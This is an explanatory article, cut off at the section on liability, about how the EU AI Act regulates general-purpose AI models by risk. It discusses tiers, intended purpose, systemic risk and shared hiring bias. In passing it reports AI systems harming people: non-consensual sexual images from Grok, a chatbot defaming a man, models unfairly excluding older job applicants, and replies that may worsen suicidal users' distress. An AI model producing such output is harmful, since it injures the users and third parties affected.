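# Risk-based regulation of general-purpose AI systems

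## What is risk-based regulation, and why do general-purpose models strain it?

Risk-based regulation imposes heavier duties on riskier activities. Regulators concentrate their inspections and paperwork on the activities likely to do the most harm and leave most others alone. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies this approach to artificial intelligence in more detail than any other law so far. Its first draft sorted AI products by intended use, but large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no particular intended use. The same model can draft a poem or advise a nurse, and the company that trained it may not know which a customer has in mind.

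### Two meanings of regulating by risk

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definition leaves open how to combine the two. Multiplying them gives the expected harm. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing €10,000 both have an expected loss of €1,000. A regulator could still reasonably treat the first as worse if losing €1 million would ruin the person who bore the loss. Harms to fundamental rights, the EU's term for the human rights that its Charter protects, have no agreed unit to multiply.

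Risk-based regulation, in the sense that matters for the AI Act, uses risk to decide how heavy regulation should be. It is often confused with regulating a risk. A rule that every kitchen must keep meat cold regulates a risk, and it applies equally to a hospital kitchen and a burger van. A council that inspects the hospital kitchen more often, because its customers are frail and numerous, is practising risk-based regulation. Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin's *The Government of Risk* (2001) is mostly about regulating risks, and compares how British governments controlled hazards as different as radon and dangerous dogs. Black and Baldwin's "Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation" (2010) deals with risk-based regulation, in which regulators rank firms by the threat each poses to the regulators' objectives and allocate their resources accordingly.

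Much of the early practice of risk-based regulation developed in Britain. Council food officers score each food business and inspect those in the highest-risk band about every six months, while those in the lowest may go three years between visits. The Financial Services Authority, the country's financial regulator until 2013, scored firms on how likely something was to go wrong and how much impact it would have, and it did not assign small firms their own supervisors. The Environment Agency scored industrial sites on their hazards and the operator's record. In each case, an official assessed a particular business and could change its score when the business changed.

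In the AI Act, by contrast, the legislators ranked the risks themselves, in advance and by category. *Prohibited AI Practices (2025)*, a legal chapter that draws on work by De Gregorio and Dunn, calls this a "top-down" approach to risk. It gives companies more certainty than an inspector's judgement would, since they can look up their product's category. But fixed categories require some feature by which to sort products, and the drafters chose the product's purpose.

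### The four tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour or character and treats those with low scores unjustifiably badly. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for recruitment. These may go on the market only if they meet requirements on matters like risk management, data quality and human oversight. The third carries transparency duties, such as requiring a chatbot to make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. The fourth covers everything else, such as spam filters, and carries no specific duties.

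Most of the Act's substantive text concerns the high-risk tier. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product that needs an independent conformity assessment, or a safety component of such a product, as with AI in some medical devices. Or it may serve one of the sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The EU has postponed the rules for both groups. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 and the rules for regulated products from 2 August 2028.

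The duties fall on two main kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work, as a hospital or an employer does, while someone chatting with an AI at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

The tiers all rely on the concept of "intended purpose". The law defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A program that ranks documents by how well they match a description belongs in the bottom tier when a company sells it for searching a library's archive. If the company sells the program to employers for ranking applicants, it is high-risk, even if the code is identical.

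The other tiers follow the same logic, though less strictly. The ban on social scoring applies to a use. The chatbot duty applies to systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", as quoted in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. In July 2026, the EU tied the definition of a safety component more closely to intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new definitions together. Under the new one, a component has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A component with another purpose still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property, so intended purpose does not decide every case.

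Two rules depart more clearly from regulating by intended purpose. The European Commission explains that providers of generative systems must put machine-readable marks on the output, a duty that depends on what the system produces. The other rule is the ninth ban, which takes effect in December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law that introduced the ban, applies it both to systems intended for such material and to the marketing of systems for which such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The maker of an ordinary image generator could therefore fall under the ban without advertising that use. Legislators wrote this rule five years after the first proposal, when general-purpose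 image tools were already in wide use, and it suggests that they no longer considered a provider's stated purpose a sufficient test.

### Models without a purpose

Sorting AI systems by purpose suited earlier machine learning. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe how traditional machine learning needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task. These models could be so specialised that one which detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did significantly worse on similar scans from another. Such a model could not be used for an unrelated task like screening job applicants. Because training fixed a model's purpose, the provider's description of that purpose gave regulators accurate information about the model.

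That link weakened in the 2010s, when developers learned to train a model on one task and then adapt it to others. It largely broke with foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. The AI Act calls these general-purpose AI models and defines them as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. *Recital (99)*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives large generative models as the typical example, since they can produce text, audio, images or video. Multimodal models handle several of these at once. Each added medium brings new uses and harms, such as misreading an X-ray once a model accepts images.

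The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems to provide legal certainty, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*. A model is the trained component, which needs other parts, such as a user interface, before people can use it as a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models. A system is general-purpose only if its model enables it to serve a variety of purposes. A hospital tool that runs on a GPT model but can only sort patients is therefore an AI system, though not a general-purpose one.

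The distinction also divides responsibility. If a software firm builds a recruitment product on another company's model, that company is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the employer who buys the product is the deployer. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, does not usually change these roles. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

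Suppose a model gives a badly wrong answer two times in every hundred, whether it is writing poetry, triaging patients or screening job applicants. A poet who gets a bad stanza deletes it. In an emergency department, two patients in every hundred join the wrong queue, and one of them may be having a heart attack. In recruitment, two applicants in every hundred lose an interview they should have had. They never see the output and will probably never learn that a machine was involved. If the errors fall mostly on women who took time out to raise children, the employer may also be discriminating unlawfully. The model's parameters and error rate are the same in all three settings, but the severity of the harm differs, and so does its probability, which depends partly on whether somebody notices the mistake in time.

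Under the AI Act, the poetry use carries transparency duties at most, while triage and recruitment are both high-risk. The model itself has no clear tier. Gstrein and colleagues observe that general-purpose AI is hard to fit into the categories because, by definition, it has no specific purpose that would place it in one.

One response is to wait until somebody gives the system a specific purpose. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. A hospital that sets up an ordinary chatbot to sort patients could therefore become a provider without having trained anything. The original provider must then help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known failure modes and giving access for testing, unless it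 has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, warns that operators must anticipate when a modification will bring new duties. It adds that purpose and risk class can be harder to determine for general-purpose systems and for agentic ones, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

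The other response, which the draft guidelines adopt, is to infer a purpose from everything the provider publishes. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the whole system as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promoted them. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

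If the Commission keeps this reading, the provider of a general chatbot can either meet the high-risk requirements for the entire product, including harmless uses such as writing poetry, or exclude recruitment, triage and the other listed uses clearly in every document. Exclusion is far cheaper, and most providers will presumably choose it. Some of the groundwork already exists. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* tells customers that the company has certain technical safeguards but also expects them to avoid the banned uses themselves. Yet a nurse in a hurry can still paste a patient's symptoms into the chatbot. The Act calls this "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and defines it as falling outside the system's intended purpose. An exclusion may therefore move the system into a lower tier, but it doesn't make the patient safer unless it changes what the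 nurse does or what the chatbot answers.

### How the Act came to cover models

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, with no separate rules for general-purpose models. It listed companies that supplied pre-trained models among several kinds of supplier that should "cooperate, as appropriate" with the providers of finished systems. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis written just after the final political deal, the Commission had narrow models in mind and expected the provider of a high-risk system to obtain whatever information it needed from its suppliers. The Commission also estimated that no more than 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. This estimate, made partly to answer critics who feared overregulation of a young market, assumed that one could tell the applications apart.

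Governments saw the difficulty before the public did. In the Council, where the member states negotiate, the Slovenian presidency of late 2021 explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. The French presidency that followed added a title on it, which extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems used in high-risk settings. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. It kept the extension, left the details to a later implementing act because the member states disagreed about them, and let providers avoid the rules by excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies.

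OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its text, so most of the debate behind that text took place before the release. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

The European Parliament was slower and so had time to react. Its position of 14 June 2023 placed duties directly on the makers of foundation models, however the models were later used. Makers would have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, reduce them with the help of independent experts, and document any they could not remove. Makers of generative models would also have to design against illegal output and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits Parliament with a better grasp of the technology, but finds that putting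 these duties under the title on high-risk uses made the text inconsistent. The duties applied regardless of use, so they did not fit under a title about particular uses.

In autumn 2023 several member states, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's approach, which gave more weight to fundamental rights. General-purpose AI was one of the most disputed subjects in the talks. Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 or 9 December (accounts differ) after a session of about 36 hours. They kept the risk tiers for AI systems and gave general-purpose models separate rules. These were based on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which imposes basic duties on all platforms and heavier ones on the very large. Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May, according to European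 Sources Online.

### The two tracks for models

*AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the law as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. People disagree about whether regulating models by their capabilities is still risk-based regulation.

The first track covers every provider of a general-purpose model and has applied since 2 August 2025. As the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out, a provider must

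- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used in training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The listed duties mostly require disclosure, and none requires a provider to make its model less likely to rank job applicants unfairly. The idea is that the firm selling the recruitment product will reduce that risk, and that it needs information about the underlying model to do so.

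The second track adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on those models. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Models trained with enough computation are presumed to pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate others based on criteria such as tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools.

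activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the main duties that providers of these models have beyond disclosure. Providers must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. These duties apply even if no customer puts the model to a high-risk use.

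When a recruitment product is built on one of the most capable models, both kinds of regulation apply. The model's provider has both sets of model duties, and from December 2027 the software firm and the employer will have high-risk duties. Protection is weaker when a manager pastes CVs into a general chatbot that runs on a less advanced model, if the chatbot's provider has properly excluded recruitment. The model's provider then has only the basic duties, and the chatbot's provider has only transparency duties. High-risk duties could fall only on the employer, and only if the manager's use legally counts as changing the system's intended purpose. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* raised a related doubt in its analysis of the deal. If systemic risk covers only what is specific to advanced models, familiar harms from smaller models might stay outside it even after they had become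 systemic.

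## How does broad reach change the risk?

Whether a familiar harm becomes systemic depends partly on how many people and organisations rely on the same model. Even a rare harm can happen many times when a model is widely used. If many organisations use one model, the same person may also encounter the same mistake at each one, and a failure in one product can spread to others that depend on it.

### Rare harms in large numbers

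Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each week. With a thousand users, its provider would expect one case in about 19 years. With 800 million users, it would expect 800 cases every week, although testers who tried a few thousand conversations before release would probably have seen none. Each user's own risk is the same either way, but for a regulator responsible for the whole population, serious harm in any given week goes from very unlikely to practically certain. The AI Act's definition of risk leaves open whether the probability for an individual or for the population counts.

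OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At its developer conference that year, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users, so the estimate amounts to about 1.2 million people a week. An estimated 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

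By autumn 2026 ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Press.pl's *OpenAI*, a Polish news report. At the 2025 rate, 1.8 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week. That rate may no longer hold, because OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and its users' behaviour changed. The users are also varied, with more than half now mainly using a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*.

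Small errors in detection greatly change such estimates. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, that would be 800,000 people, equal to two-thirds of the 1.2 million. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. The detector will still miss anyone who is planning suicide but never mentions it to the chatbot.

Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress. Some people in every society are suicidal, so any service with hundreds of millions of users, such as a telephone network or a search engine, will have many suicidal users. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who do not use it, or compare how users fare after different kinds of reply. A rising count would not establish an effect either, since it could mean that more people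 had joined or that users had become more willing to confide.

The provider controls how the chatbot replies. If one in a hundred of those 1.2 million people got a reply that made things worse, that would be 12,000 people a week. If one in a hundred called a crisis line because of the reply, just as many would get help they might not otherwise have sought. Broad reach multiplies both benefits and harms, so we can't determine which is larger from the number of users, but the answer matters more when more people are affected.

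OpenAI tested its updated model on more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, and the model gave the desired kind of reply in 91% of them. The company chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the other 9% does not show how often the model would fail in ordinary use.

### The same mistake everywhere

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and a thousand qualified people apply to all ten. The employers will wrongly reject about 1,000 of the 10,000 applications, whether or not they use the same software. If their errors are independent, about 350 applicants get no wrongful rejections, about 390 get one, and almost everyone else gets two or three. The chance that all ten employers reject a particular applicant is one in ten billion. If the employers instead use one model that makes the same decision about an applicant every time, 900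 applicants get no wrongful rejections and all ten employers reject the other 100.

This can happen even when models share only some of their errors. Suppose the employers use ten different models that all misjudge the same 5% of applicants and make independent errors on the rest, with each model's overall error rate still 10%. The chance of ten rejections is then about 5%, which is half the chance with a single shared model and 500 million times the chance with fully independent errors. No employer could detect the difference from its own records, because its error rate is 10% in all three cases.

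When many decision-makers use the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can make decisions worse even without a comparable failure. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

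If both firms use the algorithm, the second has to settle for the algorithm's second choice. With a ranking of its own, it could often have hired its first choice. When the two rankings are equally accurate, its expected gain from an independent ranking is

E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)],

where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second candidates on its own list and σ₁ is the value of the candidate whom the other firm hired. The indicator 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁) equals one when the two firms' first choices differ and zero when they coincide, so the gain comes entirely from disagreement.

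Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that this gain is positive, and that a firm hiring second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. From these assumptions, they prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though together they would have hired better people if both had kept their human evaluators. The theorem establishes only that such an algorithm exists. A perfect ranking would give the firms the two best candidates, so the problem disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough.

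*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare lost in a hiring market where firms act selfishly on shared advice. It concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. However, because overall welfare is a total, it can be high even if the same people go without interviews.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term outcome homogenisation for cases where particular individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. The paper measures this by dividing the observed rate of universal failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. A result of 1 means that failures coincide no more than chance would predict, and the result for the ten employers sharing one model is a billion.

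In one set of experiments, researchers trained models for several prediction tasks on credit and census data, using either the same records or different records from the same source. Sharing records generally made outcomes more homogeneous, but error rates were almost identical, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference. In the census data, the effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss it.

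Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on how homogeneous outcomes were. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch produced the most homogeneous outcomes, contrary to Bommasani and colleagues' prediction. In tests on text, outcomes were most homogeneous when the researchers left the foundation model's parameters unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. An employer that only writes instructions for a language model also leaves the parameters unchanged, but the experiments did not test that and used much smaller models than today's.

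Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that buying from different companies protects employers from shared errors less than one might expect. They compared models' multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, using only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than the others.

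On both leaderboards, mistakes were more alike among models from the same company. They were also more alike among more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones coincide more often.

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same quarter of applicants. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, and these rates do not distinguish them from applicants the models misjudged.

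The results changed when the researchers limited the number of jobs to 30, one at each firm, for 60 applicants. Half the applicants found work whichever models the firms used. On average, the successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all the firms shared a model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. This is a benefit for them, but the average excludes the applicants who got no job.

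Sending out many applications also helped less when firms shared a model. People who applied to 30 firms were then about twice as likely to find work as those who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random. This smaller advantage helps people who have little time to apply for jobs but hurts persistent applicants whom the shared model ranks too low.

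*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also examined age, race and sex. It tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from ten providers. Each model chose between two artificial candidates for a vacancy, in 121,600 trials across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date but kept the qualifications the same. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If the ten models chose independently and at random, they would exclude about 1% of candidates.

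The researchers tested a base version of each model, which had learned only to continue text, and a post-trained version, which had been trained further to be a useful assistant. Base models excluded 5.6% of candidates and post-trained models 17.3%. Most of the increase came from post-trained models agreeing more about qualifications, which is largely what employers want. But post-trained models also excluded 20.1% of older candidates compared with 14.5% of younger ones, and the rates for combinations of age, race and sex ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. The candidates were short synthetic profiles, and each model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the percentages may not apply to the products that employers buy.

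Past discrimination by human recruiters was less uniform. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of American employers in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who faced prejudice at one of those firms had a better chance elsewhere.

Employers have little reason to diversify on their own. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms made the best hires when they all used the latest models, even though those models' errors were correlated. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standardised audits that compare bias across firms. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to each system separately, and a system can meet them while making the same mistakes as its competitors.

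### When failures spread

The ten employers fail together because they depend on the same model, but one employer's mistake does not cause another's. In banking, failures can also spread from one institution to another. When depositors rush to withdraw money, a bank may have to sell assets at low prices, which weakens other banks that hold the same assets. EU financial law defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy.

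*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) applies to AI the lesson from finance that systemic risk depends on how the parts of a system interact and cannot be determined from the properties of a single part. Even a modest bank or AI model can be dangerous if enough others depend on it. The comparison is limited because financial markets have fairly well-defined capital rules, whereas AI systems are more opaque and can alter the information they later rely on.

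Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for deciding when a harm is systemic: the scale and scope of the expected damage, whether there is a collective harm greater than the sum of the harms to individuals, whether the damage may be irreversible, and whether the system is so complex and interconnected that failures could cascade unpredictably. When ChatGPT falsely linked a Norwegian man to the murder of children, the harm to him was serious, but Hacker and colleagues would not necessarily call it systemic if such cases remained exceptional. Plausible falsehoods would be systemic if they were so widespread that people distrusted evidence in court, even if most of them did little harm individually. The criteria have no numerical thresholds, so regulators could still disagree about when a harm becomes systemic.

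The same authors distinguish four levels at which systemic risks arise:

| Level | How the failure spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many products and organisations depend on one model or platform | One model's bias affects hiring, lending and content moderation |
| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail at the same time | Financial firms' models react alike and amplify market swings |
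| Model and platform | A large platform distributes a model's output or creates feedback loops | The chatbot Grok produces sexual images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X |
| Model and institution | An institution builds a model's errors into important decisions | Police software allocates officers using historically biased data |

The levels need different kinds of supervision. A provider can look for bias in its own model, but only someone who compares providers can discover that several models fail in the same way. Testing Grok in isolation would not reveal how far X might spread its images. With policing software, the police can reinforce the error. Officers who patrol a district more often will record more crime there, and the software may then use those records to recommend sending more officers. This can happen even if the software is neither general-purpose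 nor especially advanced.

The AI Act's focus on the most advanced models is a poor fit for risks that come from broad reach. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues find most convincing, a risk counts as systemic under the Act only if it is significantly greater in those models than in others. False statements may then fall outside the definition however many people read them, because models tend to make fewer as they improve. Hacker and colleagues suggest that false statements might still qualify, since an advanced model's errors may be more persuasive. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem because it applies its heaviest duties to platforms above a certain number of users.

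Hacker and colleagues think large-scale discrimination qualifies as a risk of advanced capability, partly because organisations use the most advanced models more widely. That argument is not entirely convincing, since how widely a model is used also depends on its price and on the products that include it. Work by Kim and colleagues suggests a better argument. If more accurate models make more similar mistakes, shared error is partly a risk of advanced capability. Yet the small models that Bone and colleagues tested also excluded many of the same people.

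### One fix for everyone

Central control also makes problems easier to repair, because a provider can change a model for all its users at once. Nobody could correct the prejudices of thousands of hiring managers that quickly. In 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. The company estimated that the update made replies that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less common across several kinds of sensitive conversation. If those estimates are right, one update improved replies to hundreds of thousands of distressed people each week, including many who would never have complained.

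OpenAI measured the improvement against its own definitions of a good reply, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians also found a smaller improvement when they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies on difficult conversations. That is still a large change for a single update, even if the exact size is uncertain.

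A central fix does not reach everyone, though, because providers of open-weight models can publish a corrected version but cannot replace the copies that other firms have already downloaded and modified. A bad update to a hosted model also spreads as quickly as a fix. The age bias that Bone and colleagues found grew during post-training, the stage at which providers also teach models to reply more safely. In Olmo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the researchers traced the increase to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. That step also improved Olmo's judgement of applicants' qualifications more than any other.

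## Should the law regulate models, uses or harms after the fact?

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment assistant on another company's language model. The assistant inherits a bias from the model and gives lower scores to applicants who have spent several years out of work, most of them women who were raising children. Legislators could put duties on the company that trained the model, or on the software firm and the employer, who choose how to use it. They could leave the rejected applicants to sue. They could also try to make society better at withstanding such harms, whoever causes them. Most people in this debate accept some mixture of these remedies but disagree about which to rely on most.

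### Regulating uses

The case for regulating uses is that a provider cannot foresee, assess and reduce the concrete risks of a model that other firms will use for many purposes, according to *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024). Rules on the model therefore regulate a technology, although the danger comes from particular applications. Ebers, a law professor, favours risk-based regulation and thinks the AI Act's model rules contradict it, partly because the Act defines systemic risk largely by impact on the EU market or society as a whole, which nobody can quantify like the probability of a particular harm.

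Ebers's best example is bias. The Act requires providers to document how they detect bias in a model, but whether an output is biased depends on the context. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of black Vikings and female popes. Showing varied people is a sensible default for pictures of doctors but not of medieval popes, so no provider can remove bias from a model in a way that works for every use. Ebers also finds some of the basic duties poorly targeted. Providers must give technical information to any firm that "intends" to build on the model, and a competitor could easily fake that intention. The duty to have a copyright policy has nothing to do with health, safety or fundamental rights.

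Ebers would still keep some of the model rules. He considers it reasonable for providers to document a model's capabilities and limits for the firms that build on it, and he wants the Commission to base the threshold for systemic risk on real-world evidence. He also criticizes the Act's list of high-risk uses, which can cover a program that only finds duplicate records unless its provider shows that it qualifies for an exemption. He would prefer regulators to judge risks case by case and weigh them against benefits, as EU law on medical devices allows. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported his research.

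A related argument rests on technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical design over another. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a CERRE paper that had support from Amazon and Microsoft, finds that the Act's original rules on AI systems met this standard. The later rules on models departed from it by using training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, to decide which duties apply. Developers can now get strong performance from less compute, for example by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. With agents, much of the risk also comes from the tasks and permissions that a deployer chooses.

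But this argument does not favour regulating uses alone. Meyers and colleagues want the law to be neutral about how firms divide the work between them. They would let the law make one firm primarily responsible before release, to avoid duplicated paperwork, but require every firm after release to share the information that others need to deal with problems. At present, a provider whose model does not pose systemic risk has no duty to monitor it after release or to exchange reports of serious incidents with the firms that build on it. A law confined to uses would not fix this. It would also favour companies that only license their models to others, since they would answer for neither the model nor the product, while a company that trained its own model and sold it as a recruitment product would answer for both.

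In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

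Newsom's objections have different remedies. Legislators could regulate uses to avoid placing heavy duties on harmless ones, but if small models can be as dangerous as large ones, they need rules that cover more models and select them by something other than size. *Small models, big threats* (2026) suggests the second approach, with benchmarks that test for abilities such as deception and closer review of any model that shows them. Newsom pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed in the previous month, and he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe. The office of Senator Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that voluntary commitments by AI companies are unenforceable and that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which also singles out the developers of the largest models.

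### Regulating models as well

*A law for foundation models* points out that European product-safety law worked well for toasters and toys because each has a narrow intended purpose. General-purpose models have many purposes, so Ebers concludes that regulators should wait until a model is put to a particular use. Others conclude that regulators must not wait, because by then the only people with legal duties are those least able to find the fault.

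The AI Now Institute, an American research group, made this case in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (April 2023), a brief by Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues that more than 50 people and organisations signed. The brief argues that firms that build products on a model usually cannot examine its training data or learn where the developer's own tests fell short. Some harms therefore "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer", meaning in the finished product. Nobody can list every use of an adaptable model, so it makes sense to look for sources of harm that many uses share. The brief also opposes letting developers escape responsibility by excluding high-risk uses in their terms, and compares such disclaimers to privacy notices, which inform few people.

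The German AI Association (2023), a business group, warned that firms using a model for high-risk purposes would face costly compliance work and unmanageable liability risk if the model's capabilities were not adequately documented. Many of those firms are small, and the association expected them to adopt less AI as a result.

The software firm that sells the recruitment assistant can repair some of the model's faults itself. It can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break and compare the scores, without seeing any training data. It can then change its instructions to the model or hide the dates, although hiding them also removes information about experience. A better argument for regulating the model's provider is that it could reduce duplicated spending. If 500 firms built recruitment products on the same model and each spent €20,000 looking for the same bias, they would spend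 €10 million in total. The provider could run a common set of tests once and share the results. Each firm would still have to check its own product, because job descriptions and instructions affect the scores, but it would know which faults to look for.

Other harms involve no downstream firm. Gebru and colleagues cite models that memorised phone numbers, addresses and medical documents from their training data and reproduced them. That can happen in a casual conversation, which doesn't fall under any listed use. A provider can also test for some dangerous abilities, such as writing working malicious software, without foreseeing each use.

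Hacker and colleagues offer a reading of the Act that would partly answer the complaint that it regulates technology and ignores risk. They argue that a model with advanced capabilities should fall under the heaviest rules only if it also poses systemic risk as the Act defines it. A very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might then escape those rules. But the Act already places substantial duties to manage risk only on providers of models with systemic risk, and this reading would narrow the reach of those duties further.

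Rules on models are less effective when other people can change the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers several duties that could help, including making the original developer monitor modifications, vet customers, or block fine-tuning above a set amount of compute. The developer can do these things when customers use the model through its servers, but not once they have downloaded it. Risks can also grow while the model stays the same. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), people can gain dangerous capabilities by combining an existing model with sensitive biological data, and a test of the model alone would miss this. Some scholars would regulate the largest developers as companies, whichever models they release.

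### Relying on liability

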